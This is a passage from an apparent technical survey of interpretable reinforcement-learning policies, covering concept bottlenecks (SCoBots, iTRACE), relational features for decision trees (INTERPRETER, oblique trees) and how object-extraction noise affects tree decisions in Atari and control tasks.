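The objects are the first bottleneck, and the relations between them are the second. Nothing in the second stage is learned, so the feature "vertical distance between player and ball" does measure that distance if the extractor has found both objects correctly. The tree can also test object properties directly if the designer lets them pass through the second stage. In one Skiing decision, the tree steers right because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels, and anyone who knows the game can judge whether that rule is sensible.

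Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots on nine Atari games, with 20 million frames of training and three random seeds per agent. The comparison agents were convolutional networks that received four stacked frames. For the "guided" SCoBots in the table, people removed unnecessary concepts and actions and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Convolutional network | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided |
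|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,126.7 | 5,080.0 | 5,043.3 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790.0 | 2,776.6 | 4,050.0 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837.3 | 1,055.3 | 2,411.3 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

They conclude that SCoBots at least match the convolutional agents in all nine games and do slightly better in five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. The scores mostly support this, but in Boxing only the unguided version was better. The guided score in Tennis was 0.0 in every run, and an agent that never lets a point finish would get the same score.

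The convolutional agents were also a fairly weak baseline. On an older version of the games, the same kind of network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. That version doesn't repeat actions at random, and the training there limited the size of rewards, which usually makes learning more stable. Delfosse and colleagues left out this limit for both kinds of agent in the main comparison. The results are good evidence that a short list of named quantities is enough to play these games reasonably well, but weaker evidence that SCoBots would match a well-tuned network.

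The scores also depend on two kinds of outside help. OCAtari supplied the objects, so SCoBots did not have to detect them in the pixels. Delfosse and colleagues tested the effect of artificial noise separately. People who knew the games also chose the concepts for the guided agents. For example, they removed colour values in all nine games, and in Pong they removed the opponent's paddle because agents had relied on it instead of the ball.

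Choosing concepts by hand can raise or lower an agent's score. In Seaquest, the score more than doubled when the experts removed every relation and kept only properties such as class, position and orientation. In Boxing, they removed the previous positions and all measures of speed, so the agent could no longer tell how the boxers were moving, which may be why its score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. Using fewer concepts also saves time. The number of object pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, from 3 pairs for 3 objects to 190 for 20. Training on Seaquest took about 25 hours with all the concepts and 9 hours with the selected ones, compared with 11 hours for the convolutional network.

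In Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents also received extra rewards computed from the concepts, so their scores there don't show the effect of the bottleneck alone. Skiing waits until the end of a run to reward the player for passing between flags, and agents without guidance did worse than random play. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them and kept skiing only after they added a reward for speed. Named concepts make such rewards easy to write, but don't prevent mistakes in them.

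### iTRACE: a language model proposes the features

SCoBots depend on people to choose the concepts, and on a program written for each game to find the objects. iTRACE, which *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces, hands most of this work to vision-language models. It builds an extractor as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a short description of the game and some example frames, and lists the features that matter for the next action. It also marks those that require more than one frame, such as speed.
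2. A segmentation model, Segment Anything, divides the example frames into regions, and a vision-language model labels each region as, for instance, skier, tree or decoration.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the labelled examples and writes a program that computes the features from the regions of any new frame.
4. The program processes 10,000 frames, and a small convolutional network learns to predict its outputs directly from the images.

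The last step is necessary because segmentation is slow. In Skiing, the program took about 76 seconds to process 32 frames, while the network took 0.004 seconds. The process is not quite automatic, because the researchers manually adapted the code that calculates speeds so that it could run on many frames at once.

These are the features that GPT-4o chose:

| Game | Features |
|---|---|
| Skiing | positions of the next gate and the nearest tree; the skier's horizontal position and speed |
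| BabyAI | position of the red ball and whether it is visible; whether the way is blocked ahead, to the left and to the right |
| Highway | the agent's position and speed; whether there are lanes above and below; position and speed of the relevant car in each of three lanes |

All of these are understandable, and each game has at most 11. When there are several objects of the same kind, the instructions prioritise the one most likely to affect the next action, usually the closest, so the policy doesn't need separate inputs for every tree on the slope.

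The final policy is a differentiable tree trained from reward with PPO. Each inner node has a weight for every feature, but tests only the feature with the largest weight. As in SYMPOL, the tests stay hard during play. Unlike in an ordinary tree, each leaf contains a weighted sum of a few features for every action, and a higher sum makes that action more likely. A reader can follow the path to a leaf as usual, but then has to calculate the sums to see which action is most likely.

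In BabyAI, an agent has to walk to a red ball in a grid world. When no ball is visible, the extractor sets the ball's position to (0, −5) and its visibility to 0. In one such case, with no walls nearby, the tree sensibly turned the agent left to look for the ball.

In all three games, the tree did better than an ordinary neural network with the same features, and nearly as well as a convolutional network that received the images. The ordinary network probably did worse because it trained less well, since a network can approximate almost any such tree. The researchers did not directly test whether people understand the trees.

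### Accuracy compared with what?

The small network in iTRACE predicted most yes-or-no features with more than 95% accuracy and most numerical features with a mean squared error below 0.005. The typical deviation is the square root of that error, so it is larger. If positions are fractions of the picture's size, the largest error in Skiing, 0.0039, corresponds to a typical deviation of about 6% of the width or height. In Highway, the error for the position of one neighbouring car was 1.153, compared with less than 0.03 for the other two.

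More importantly, these numbers measure how closely the network matches the generated program, not the true state of the game. If the program mistakes a decoration at the bottom of the screen for the skier, a network that copies the mistake perfectly has an error of zero. This could happen, because the labels in some of the Skiing examples confused the skier with decorations or marked only part of the skier. The researchers argue that the program can still work if enough regions have the right label, and the good returns suggest that it did to some extent. But returns are indirect evidence, as INSIGHT's inaccurate Freeway coordinates showed.

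To guard against bad programs, the researchers generated 50 per game, discarded those that crashed or always gave the same output, and chose the largest group with identical outputs. In Skiing, 36 of the 50 agreed. In BabyAI and Highway, the largest group had only two programs, which the researchers attribute mainly to different ways of scaling distances. Even broad agreement wouldn't prove that a program is correct, since the same model wrote all of them from the same examples. BabyAI and Highway can output their full state, so the researchers could have compared the programs' outputs with the true values in those two games.

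GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and current models are much better at interpreting images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less there than on text.

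Harder tests of vision show larger gaps. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 items in all three runs, though this figure predates an update that added results for GPT-6 Astra. The remaining weaknesses include locating and tracking objects, which a game extractor has to do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions of a drawing. People solved 96.1% of its tasks, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Those results are from July 2026, and newer models may do better. The items in such tests are also chosen to be hard, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on a plain game screen.

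iTRACE uses the vision-language model only while the extractor is being built, so a perception error then can affect every later frame in the same way. Such a systematic error permanently gives a feature the wrong meaning, whereas an occasional error during play might only lose the agent a point. But systematic errors are easier to find. A person who drew the extracted positions on a hundred varied frames would probably notice if the skier's marker was on a decoration.

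### Residual connections

If the concepts leave out something the policy needs, the designer can let extra information bypass them. A residual connection adds a few unnamed numbers r, which a network computes from the frame, so the policy becomes a = f(ĉ, r). In the Pong example without the ball's direction, r could encode the direction, and the tree could then treat approaching and departing balls differently. The tree's return could recover even if nobody identified what was missing.

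The drawback is that the tree may now contain tests such as "r3 is above 0.7", which are as hard to interpret as the tests on F13 in ReShap. Zabounidis and colleagues included an optional residual layer in earlier work on teams of agents. Delfosse and colleagues mention this layer but left it out of SCoBots to keep them understandable. They do let object properties bypass the relations, but this doesn't hurt interpretability because those properties have names.

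Residual connections also make interventions less reliable. The concept loss applies only to ĉ, so r can encode the ball's height too. If someone overwrites the height in ĉ and the action stays the same, they might conclude that the height doesn't matter, even though the policy still uses it through r.

If f is a tree, a designer can at least measure the extent of the problem by counting the decisions whose path includes a test on r. If 90 of 100 decisions use only named features, those 90 remain readable, though the other 10 may be the ones that determine the game's outcome. VIPER's weights could help to check this, because they estimate how much return a wrong move would lose in each state.

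The designer can also use the residual connection temporarily, to find what the concept list lacks. If adding r raises the return substantially, the designer can look for states with identical concepts but very different values of Q, as DRS does, and compare their frames. In Pong, these pairs would show the ball at the same height but moving in opposite directions. The designer could then add the ball's horizontal velocity to the list and remove r.

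## Relations between objects, and why trees need them as inputs

Even with exact coordinates for every object, a tree can need hundreds of leaves to express "the ball is above the paddle", because each axis-aligned split tests one height and the rule compares two. If the tree receives the difference between the heights as an input, one test is enough. This difference is a relational feature, meaning a quantity computed from two or more objects, or from one object over time, such as its speed.

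### How many leaves one comparison takes

Let x be the height of the ball and y the height of the paddle, both whole numbers from 1 to n. The tree must output "yes" if x is greater than y, and "no" otherwise. The possible pairs form an n by n grid. Each test restricts either x or y to a range, so the pairs that reach a given leaf form a rectangle.

On the diagonal of the grid, x equals y and the answer is "no". If one leaf contained both (3, 3) and (7, 7), it would also contain (7, 3), because each leaf covers a rectangle. But the answer at (7, 3) is "yes", since 7 is greater than 3, so the leaf would be wrong for at least one of these cells. The same is true of any two cells on the diagonal, so its n cells need n separate leaves.

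On the line of cells from (2, 1) to (n, n − 1), just beside the diagonal, x is one greater than y and the answer is "yes". A leaf containing both (4, 3) and (8, 7) would also contain (4, 7), where the answer is "no". These n − 1 cells therefore each need their own leaf. They can't share leaves with the n diagonal cells, where the answer is "no", so an error-free tree needs at least 2n − 1 leaves.

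For 160 possible heights, that makes 319 leaves, compared with two if x − y is an input. A tree can have exactly 319 leaves if it tests whether x is 1, then whether y is 1, then whether x is 2, and so on, but some decisions then take 318 tests. If it instead halves the range of both heights at each stage, no decision takes more than 16 tests, but the tree has 478 leaves.

Small errors often do no harm, since the paddle in Pong is 16 pixels high. If the tree may be wrong whenever the heights differ by less than d pixels, it can group the heights into blocks of d pixels and compare only the blocks, which takes 2n/d − 1 leaves. The rectangle argument still applies to cells that are far enough apart, so the tree needs at least about n/d leaves. The smallest possible tree therefore has between 40 and 79 leaves with d = 4, and between 20 and 39 with d = 8.

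A single comparison can thus take dozens of tests. As with pixel tests, the tree has to repeat them in every branch that needs the comparison, and a reader has to notice that they amount to one rule. This may partly explain why VIPER's Pong trees, which had positions and velocities as inputs but no differences between objects, needed hundreds of nodes for a perfect return.

### Why a neural network can do without them

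Every neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a network can subtract one input from another by itself. If a neuron gives x a weight of 1 and y a weight of −1, and turns negative sums into zero, its output is positive exactly when x is greater than y.

Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, tested which calculated features different models can learn from the raw inputs. A network with five hidden layers learned both differences and counts, such as how many of 50 inputs were switched on. Random forests of 100 trees failed at counts because, as Heaton explains, a tree can only combine inputs by branching. The forests passed the test on differences, but it was lenient, allowing a mean squared error of 0.05, or a typical error of about 0.22, for the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1.

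Delfosse and colleagues tested this in games by removing the relations from SCoBots, whose final tree imitates a small neural network. Without relations, the network's score changed significantly in only one of nine games, Seaquest, while the tree's score fell in six. They give the same reason, that a network can recompute the relations internally but a tree can't. The Seaquest result is hard to interpret because the guided agents in that game already had no relations among their inputs.

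Some relations are difficult for networks as well. In Pong it often matters more where the ball will arrive than where it is now. If it doesn't bounce off a wall first, its height on arrival is

landing_y = ball_y + ball_vy · (paddle_x − ball_x) / ball_vx

Suppose the ball is at x = 100 and height 120, and moves 4 pixels right and 2 pixels up per frame. The paddle is at x = 142, so the ball arrives at height 120 + 2 · 42/4 = 141. If the paddle is at height 130, the ball is currently 10 pixels below it but will arrive 11 pixels above it. A tree that tests ball_y − paddle_y initially moves the paddle the wrong way.

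Since velocity is a difference between two positions, this formula contains a ratio of two differences. None of the four kinds of model in Heaton's experiment learned such a ratio, probably in part because it becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero. Supplying the landing height may therefore help the teacher as well as the tree.

### INTERPRETER: every pairwise difference as an input

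Instead of choosing relations by hand, a program can supply all the simple ones and let CART pick. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called INTERPRETER. On Atari it starts from OCAtari's object coordinates and works as follows:

1. Remove ("mask") every feature that never changes, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong.
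2. Collect 10,000 steps of play and label each state with the teacher's action, as in VIPER.
3. Add the difference between every pair of features to each recorded state.
4. Fit a tree to all the data so far with CART, with a fixed maximum number of leaves.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are ten trees, keep the one that plays best, and convert it into a short Python program, which people can also edit.

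Because the features include each object's previous position, the differences measure motion as well as distance. CART treats each difference like any other feature.

With 64 nodes, about half of them leaves, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, as few as 16 nodes were enough. When Kohler and colleagues left out the differences, no tree came close to its teacher on Atari. This is unsurprising for trees of this size, given the leaf bound. Even a tree that used all 32 of its leaves to compare two heights in a range of 160 pixels could do so only to within 5 to 10 pixels. Larger axis-aligned trees can play well, as VIPER's did in Pong.

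Kohler and colleagues also tried the sampling weights that had made VIPER's Pong trees much smaller, but trees of the same size played about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest this may be because their trees can test differences, because they limited the leaves rather than the depth, or because their teachers didn't estimate Q well. If the first explanation is right, VIPER's weights helped partly by making up for missing relations.

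### Where differences were not enough

INTERPRETER did not match its teacher in Tennis, even with 64 nodes. A player in Tennis can be on either side of the net, and the teacher plays differently on each. Two 32-node programs, one for each side, played better together than one 64-node program. The choice between them depends on whether the player's vertical position minus the opponent's is positive, and CART already had that difference as an input. The single tree therefore fell short at least partly because CART searches for tests greedily, which better inputs don't fix.

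The programs also failed on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper, though they matched the teacher on two others, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. These robots need continuous forces, while each leaf of an INTERPRETER tree outputs a fixed value. A difference with weights of 1 and −1 also can't express a rule such as "the angle plus a fifth of the angular velocity". Kohler and colleagues mention other weights as a possible extension.

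Later methods learn the weights. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) searches for splits on weighted sums of any number of features, and puts a linear model in each leaf so that the force can vary smoothly. The paper tests it on nine control tasks, including Hopper but not Walker2d. ORCAID's policies did at least as well as CART's axis-aligned trees in all nine, and were smaller in all but HalfCheetah. CART's leaves output fixed values, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to ORCAID's splits rather than its linear leaves.

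Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, isolate the effect of the splits somewhat better. On the simulated moon landing, they trained an oblique tree directly from reward, and each of its leaves is just one of four actions. With 32 leaves it scored 252.5, slightly more than a neural network of similar size. A VIPER tree of the same depth scored 86.7, and VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves to score about as well as the oblique tree. The training methods also differ, so the splits may not explain the whole gap.

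The drawback, as Marton described, is that oblique splits with many nonzero weights are hard to read. In Panda and colleagues' tree, each of the 31 tests can combine all eight features, and in HalfCheetah a single ORCAID test can involve 17. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models to judge the results. All six preferred ORCAID's rules to ordinary trees in seven tasks and split evenly in the other two. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a study with people to future work, so it is still unclear whether people find these rules easy to follow.

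Learned weights are no substitute for a feature extractor either, and Panda and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for images.

### What all the differences cost

With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of inputs grows roughly with p². The table gives figures for two Atari games. The last column assumes 100,000 recorded states (the total from ten rounds) and eight bytes per number.

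| Game | Features | Differences | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, all features | 172 | 14,706 | 11.9 GB |
| Seaquest, after masking | 54 | 1,431 | 1.2 GB |
| Tennis (masking removes nothing) | 16 | 120 | 0.1 GB |

Kohler and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop processor. Without masking, the runs on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Space Invaders ran out of memory, and they recorded a random player's score for those runs. The large benefit they report from masking therefore comes partly from avoiding these memory failures, and doesn't show that CART finds worse trees when constant features are present. They also warn that masking may not be enough in games with more objects.

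A long list of inputs also gives CART more chances to choose a test that happens to fit the data but makes no sense. The Pong program from Kohler and colleagues tests the ball's horizontal position minus its vertical position, and their Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. They argue that differences remain understandable because they represent distances along one axis, which is true of the ball's height minus the paddle's height, but these two tests mix horizontal and vertical positions.

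The same thing happened outside games. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which prescribes fixed amounts on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. The program reproduced every decision, but with tests such as "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −39.5". A reader who didn't already know the expert's rule would have trouble recovering it from these tests.

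A designer could prevent much of this by subtracting only quantities of the same kind, such as heights from heights. If half of Seaquest's 54 features were horizontal and half vertical, this would also cut the number of differences from 1,431 to 702.

### Who chooses the relations

In every method, someone has to decide which relations the tree may use. Kohler and colleagues say that INTERPRETER works without human priors, but they decided to supply differences rather than, say, ratios, and OCAtari's designers decided what counts as an object. These choices are at least the same for every Atari game and don't depend on how to win any of them.

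SCoBots rely more on knowledge of the particular game. Delfosse and colleagues wrote a list of relations that includes distances, speed, the midpoint between two objects, and the point where one object's path will meet another object. For the guided agents, people then chose relations from this list for each game. They kept distances along an axis in eight of nine games and straight-line distance in none. They kept the midpoint only in Skiing, where the player must pass between two flags, and the meeting point only in Tennis, where the player must reach the ball. Selecting these features requires already knowing an important part of how to play.

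Critics can therefore object that the designer solved the game and the tree only reads off the answer. An older Atari system shows how useful relations can be. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced Blob-PROST, which finds patches of a single colour and records their positions relative to one another in space and time. Each feature is a yes-or-no value, such as whether something green is five tiles above something blue. The agent estimates returns with a weighted sum of these features. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the developers concluded that their fixed features were as good as those learned by DQN.

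Blob-PROST partly supports the objection, since its relations were good enough to leave only a very simple decision rule to learn. But it used the same features for every game, so they can't contain the solution to a particular one. There are 114,702,400 of them, and although most never occur in a given game, the agent still had to learn which ones matter. An agent given a short list of features chosen for one game has much less to learn.

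The extreme case is a feature that almost is the policy. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a tree of depth 7. Besides the four physical quantities in the task, they gave the tree a feature they call Pole Urgency:

urgency = angle + K · angular velocity

K is a constant that sets how much the angular velocity counts. If the pole leans to the right by 0.05 radians but is swinging back at 0.2 radians per second, with K = 0.5 the urgency is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The negative sign means that the pole will soon lean to the left. The tree can detect this with one test of the urgency, but would need many tests if it used the angle and the angular velocity separately.

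The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as its teacher did. However, Al-Tamari and Kadour took the formula from a classical controller, which sets the force in proportion to this kind of sum. Even a single-test rule that pushes the cart right when the urgency is positive and left when it is negative would be a crude controller, so the tree mostly had to learn how hard to push and how to keep the cart from drifting away.

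Al-Tamari and Kadour don't report a tree without the feature or the value of K they used, so how much the feature helped is unknown. Training two more trees would have answered most of this question. If a tree of depth 7 also balanced the pole without the feature, the feature was unnecessary. If a tree with only one or two tests, all on the feature, did nearly as well as the full tree, the formula contained most of the solution.

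The tree would be just as readable, because the formula is fixed and short. An engineer can check it directly, which isn't possible with a feature that a network has learned. But the tree's success would then be weak evidence that the method can find good policies for tasks that nobody has already solved, and a designer would have to find a suitable formula for each new game.

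## What extraction errors do to a tree's decisions

A feature extractor rarely measures values from the screen exactly. An error can affect a tree's decision only if it moves a value across a threshold. When that happens, the frame goes down the other branch, just as it would if the wrong value were correct.

### How often a test flips

Suppose the extractor's errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the true value lies a distance m (the margin) from the threshold. The test gives the wrong answer, or flips, with probability

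P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If s is 3 pixels, this gives:

| Margin | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 15.9% |
| 6 pixels | 2.3% |
| 10 pixels | 0.04% |

If a decision passes through three tests with these margins and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them flips is 0.841 · 0.977 · 0.9996 = 0.822. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one flip, nearly all of it from the test with the smallest margin. The risk also grows with path length, even when margins are moderate. Ten tests with margins of 6 pixels have a 21% chance of at least one flip.

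A flipped test doesn't always change the action, because both branches may lead to leaves with the same action. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, show how to calculate the exact probability that a tree's output stays the same. The tree's thresholds divide the input space into boxes with one output each. Their method calculates the probability that the noisy input falls into each box, then adds the probabilities for the boxes that share the original output. This is possible because a tree's boundaries are explicit. For a neural network, this probability usually has to be estimated by sampling.

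The harm from an extraction error also varies by state, and VIPER's weights reflect this. When the ball in Pong is about four pixels above the paddle, moving up and staying put are almost equally good, and the agent can usually correct a mistake at its next decision.

Errors can also change a neural network's decisions, because networks have boundaries between actions too. But a network can combine many inputs before selecting an action, and independent errors partly cancel in a sum. This can't happen in an axis-aligned test, which uses only one feature.

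### Noise in differences and speeds

The relational features that make trees small can also increase the errors. If the heights of the ball and the paddle have independent errors with standard deviation s, their difference has an error with standard deviation s√2, or 4.2 pixels for s = 3. When the true value is 3 pixels from a split's threshold, the chance that the error changes the result of the split is 16% for a single height and 24% for the difference.

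Extraction errors also affect the ball's calculated speed, which is again off by 4.2 pixels per frame. When the ball approaches at 4 pixels per frame, the root test of the hand-written Pong tree, "ball_vx > 0", therefore comes out false in 17% of frames, and the paddle does not move. The predicted landing height is even more sensitive. With the ball 42 pixels from the paddle, an error of 4.2 pixels per frame in its vertical speed shifts the predicted landing point by 4.2 · 42/4, or about 44 pixels.

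Subtracting one object's coordinate from another's cancels any error they share. If the extractor places everything three pixels too low, the ball's height minus the paddle's height is still correct. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) tested this with neural agents on Atari games by adding the same offset to all coordinates. Two kinds of agent with ordinary coordinates lost 50% and 44% of their performance. The same kinds of agent lost only about 1% and 5% when they received positions relative to an anchor object, usually the player.

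The drawback is that an error in the anchor's position affects every feature. If the extractor places the paddle six pixels too high, all the tests on distances to the paddle shift together, so they no longer flip independently. Derstroff and colleagues assume that the extractor always locates the anchor, and leave the effect of imperfect detection to future work.

### Missed objects

Missing an object altogether can cause a much larger error. In the earlier Pong example, the ball moves from x = 96 to x = 100 and is at height 120, while the paddle is at height 100. If the extractor misses the ball in the second frame and the program fills the ball's slot with zeros, the ball's calculated speed is −96 pixels per frame. The tree then follows the branch for a ball moving away and leaves the paddle where it is. If the program kept the old speed and replaced only the height with zero, the ball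 would appear 100 pixels below the paddle, and the tree would move the paddle down.

Both readings are more than 90 pixels from the nearest threshold, so anyone using that margin to measure confidence would consider these decisions practically certain.

Setting the relation itself to zero when the ball is missing causes a different mistake. A height difference of zero also means that the ball is level with the paddle, so a tree can't tell from that feature alone whether the ball is missing or the paddle is well placed. The column that records whether the ball is present solves this if the tree has learned to test it.

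### Agents with artificial noise

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether SCoBots can learn from imperfect object lists. They took OCAtari's nearly exact lists, removed objects with a probability of 5%, and added normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained with this noise scored about as well as agents trained without it in eight of nine games, all except Kangaroo.

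These agents were the neural networks that SCoBots use before distillation. Delfosse and colleagues did not report scores for distilled trees under noise, so the test shows that the features still contained enough information to play, but not that a tree could use it. The noise was also fairly mild. It included no false objects or wrong labels, and random omissions rarely hide an object for several frames in a row. A real detector may keep missing the ball in the same part of the screen.

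The more recent *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) tests a system closer to a readable policy. In this system, NEXUS, a few readable rules choose among skills such as "surface" or "fight enemies", and neural networks carry out the skills. The test doubled the rate of missed objects to 10% and kept the error of 3 pixels, but replaced a missing object's values with those from the previous step instead of zeros.

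In Seaquest, all methods lost a lot of performance when the noise appeared only after training, but NEXUS agents lost little when they had also trained with it. In Kangaroo, adding noise only after training raised the scores. Emunds and colleagues suspect that noise during training increases exploration and reduces reliance on accidental patterns, but that can't explain a gain in agents that trained without noise. Kangaroo scores also vary widely between training runs (1,030 ± 553 for the version with fixed rules), so the gain may be due to chance. The rules probably tolerate small errors, since the value checked by a test such as "oxygen is low" is rarely close to the threshold, but the neural skills do all the precise steering.

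Larger errors can remove the benefit of coordinates. Baghel and Chopra added noise to the true coordinates they gave to two language models playing Breakout. With errors of roughly 16 to 20 pixels, GPT-4o's average score fell from 86 to 43. Claude Sonnet 4's average varied between 53 and 88 across noise levels. At twice that error, coordinates gave no clear advantage over the picture alone.

### A complete agent on extracted objects

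Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting built a version of SCoBots that plays from the screen, using SPACE and MOC instead of OCAtari. A classifier assigns each object to the nearest cluster of similar appearance codes, and the clusters get their names from a few labelled examples. If an object is missing, all relations that involve it are zero. A network with one or two hidden layers learns to play from the relations. ECLAIRE, which replaces VIPER, then turns the network into if-then rules using 50,000 recorded states. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest confidence.

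The rules compare features with thresholds, as a tree does, so extraction errors should affect them similarly. But the agent's policy is hard to read. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that it has many rules with long conditions, and that rules with conflicting actions can apply to the same state.

Every network was trained both on exact objects from OCAtari and on extracted objects. "All relations" below means all the features, and "selected" means a shorter set that people chose for the game. The numbers are average returns over five games, with the standard deviation across them.

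**Pong (maximum 21)**

| Policy and objects | All relations, two layers | All relations, one layer | Selected, two layers | Selected, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, exact | 17.4 ± 1.6 | 17.0 ± 2.3 | 19.0 ± 1.9 | 14.6 ± 1.0 |
| Rules, exact | 4.8 ± 5.7 | −15.8 ± 3.1 | 15.0 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 2.4 |
| Network, extracted | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 16.8 ± 2.3 | −1.0 ± 6.6 |
| Rules, extracted | −7.6 ± 9.2 | −3.2 ± 6.3 | 14.4 ± 2.6 | −3.8 ± 3.4 |

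**Boxing (maximum 100)**

| Policy and objects | All relations, two layers | All relations, one layer | Selected, two layers | Selected, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, exact | 93.0 ± 3.9 | 97.0 ± 2.5 | 78.8 ± 4.7 | 47.4 ± 10.1 |
| Rules, exact | 91.2 ± 7.7 | 77.4 ± 14.3 | 67.2 ± 6.7 | 46.0 ± 5.7 |
| Network, extracted | 65.0 ± 11.3 | 56.8 ± 4.4 | 39.8 ± 12.9 | 38.4 ± 9.3 |
| Rules, extracted | 51.8 ± 8.2 | 9.2 ± 11.5 | 37.8 ± 16.8 | 38.2 ± 6.0 |

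In Boxing, object extraction was the main problem. With all relations and two layers, the network's return fell from 93.0 on exact objects to 65.0 on extracted ones, and rule extraction reduced it by another 13.2 points, to 51.8. With exact objects, rule extraction reduced the return by only 1.8 points. This suggests that hard thresholds hurt performance more when their inputs are noisy, as the flip calculation predicts.

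In Pong, object extraction barely affected the best combination, whose rules scored 15.0 on exact objects and 14.4 on extracted ones. But the other three rule sets had negative returns on extracted objects. Rule extraction was often a bigger problem than object extraction. With all relations and two layers, it lowered the return by 12.6 points even on exact objects.

Five games per agent are enough to support only some of these conclusions. The standard error of an average score is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √5. For the 28-point drop in Boxing, the standard error of the difference is about 5, so the two networks clearly differ. For the 0.6-point drop in Pong, a 95% interval runs from a loss of nearly 5 points to a gain of about 3.5, so the rules may have lost several points or none. In Boxing, rule extraction lowered the score by 13.2 points with noisy inputs and by 1.8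 without noise, but this difference is only about one and a half standard errors from zero and could well be due to chance.

Each network also had only one training run, so the standard deviations show how much one agent's scores vary between games, not how much the results would change with another run. However, the network scored lower on extracted objects in all eight comparisons, which is reasonable evidence that extraction errors generally lower scores.

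Detection scores did not predict these losses. Boxing had the best F1 score of the games tested, while Pong's was slightly lower because the extractor often missed the ball. Grandien and colleagues mention that their tracker can fail when objects overlap for several frames, which may have contributed to the losses in Boxing, where the two players fight at close range. They left Skiing out of the playing experiments, partly because the game is hard to learn from reward. Its extractor also misidentified many trees as the player.

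Later work has not settled how extraction errors affect a tree's decisions. iTRACE produces a tree that uses learned features, but *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* doesn't compare it with a tree trained on exact features. The 2026 experiments with NEXUS and anchor-relative coordinates took their objects from the game's internal state, so they didn't test extraction errors.

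### Filtering over time

Errors in successive frames partly cancel, so a program can reduce them by combining frames. It can also calculate the ball's speed from positions three frames apart instead of one. The true change is then 12 pixels instead of 4, but the error is still 4.2 pixels. This lowers the chance of getting the direction wrong from 17% to 0.2%, although the program detects a bounce slightly later.

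A Kalman filter can reduce extraction errors. It predicts each object's position from its previous position and speed, then averages the prediction with the new measurement, weighting the more certain one more heavily. If both have independent errors of 3 pixels, the average has an error of 2.1, and a test with a margin of 3 pixels flips 8% of the time instead of 16%. When the extractor misses an object, the filter can use the prediction alone. Repeating the last position instead would make the ball's speed zero and stop the paddle. Both SCoBots papers suggest Kalman filters, but neither tests one.

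The best evidence that memory helps comes from robotics. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tested a neural policy that relies on a detector to box its target. Deleting 60% of the boxes cut its score from 89.4% to 25.7%, but a version anchored to the target in the first frame still scored 80.8%. The ball in Pong keeps moving, so a tree would need to predict its position rather than use a fixed anchor.

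Filtering does not remove constant errors. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a robot hand performed well despite random errors in the estimated positions of objects. But on a task with a syringe, a large constant offset made the policy perform worse than one that received no object positions. Calibrating the extractor against true positions can correct such an offset.

### Training on noisy features

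The Pong results support training a policy on the extractor's actual output. Networks trained on perfect positions averaged −11 when they played with positions from MOC, while the best networks that Grandien and colleagues trained on extracted positions scored 16.8. The experiments differ in other ways, such as the classifier and tracker, but the gap is large and agrees with the Seaquest results from NEXUS.

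When distilling a tree, recording the extractor's output alongside the teacher's actions lets CART learn from the extractor's errors. For example, it can learn that a ball height of exactly zero means the ball is missing, and give that case its own branch. Random errors are harder to learn from because they blur the boundary between actions and add label noise.

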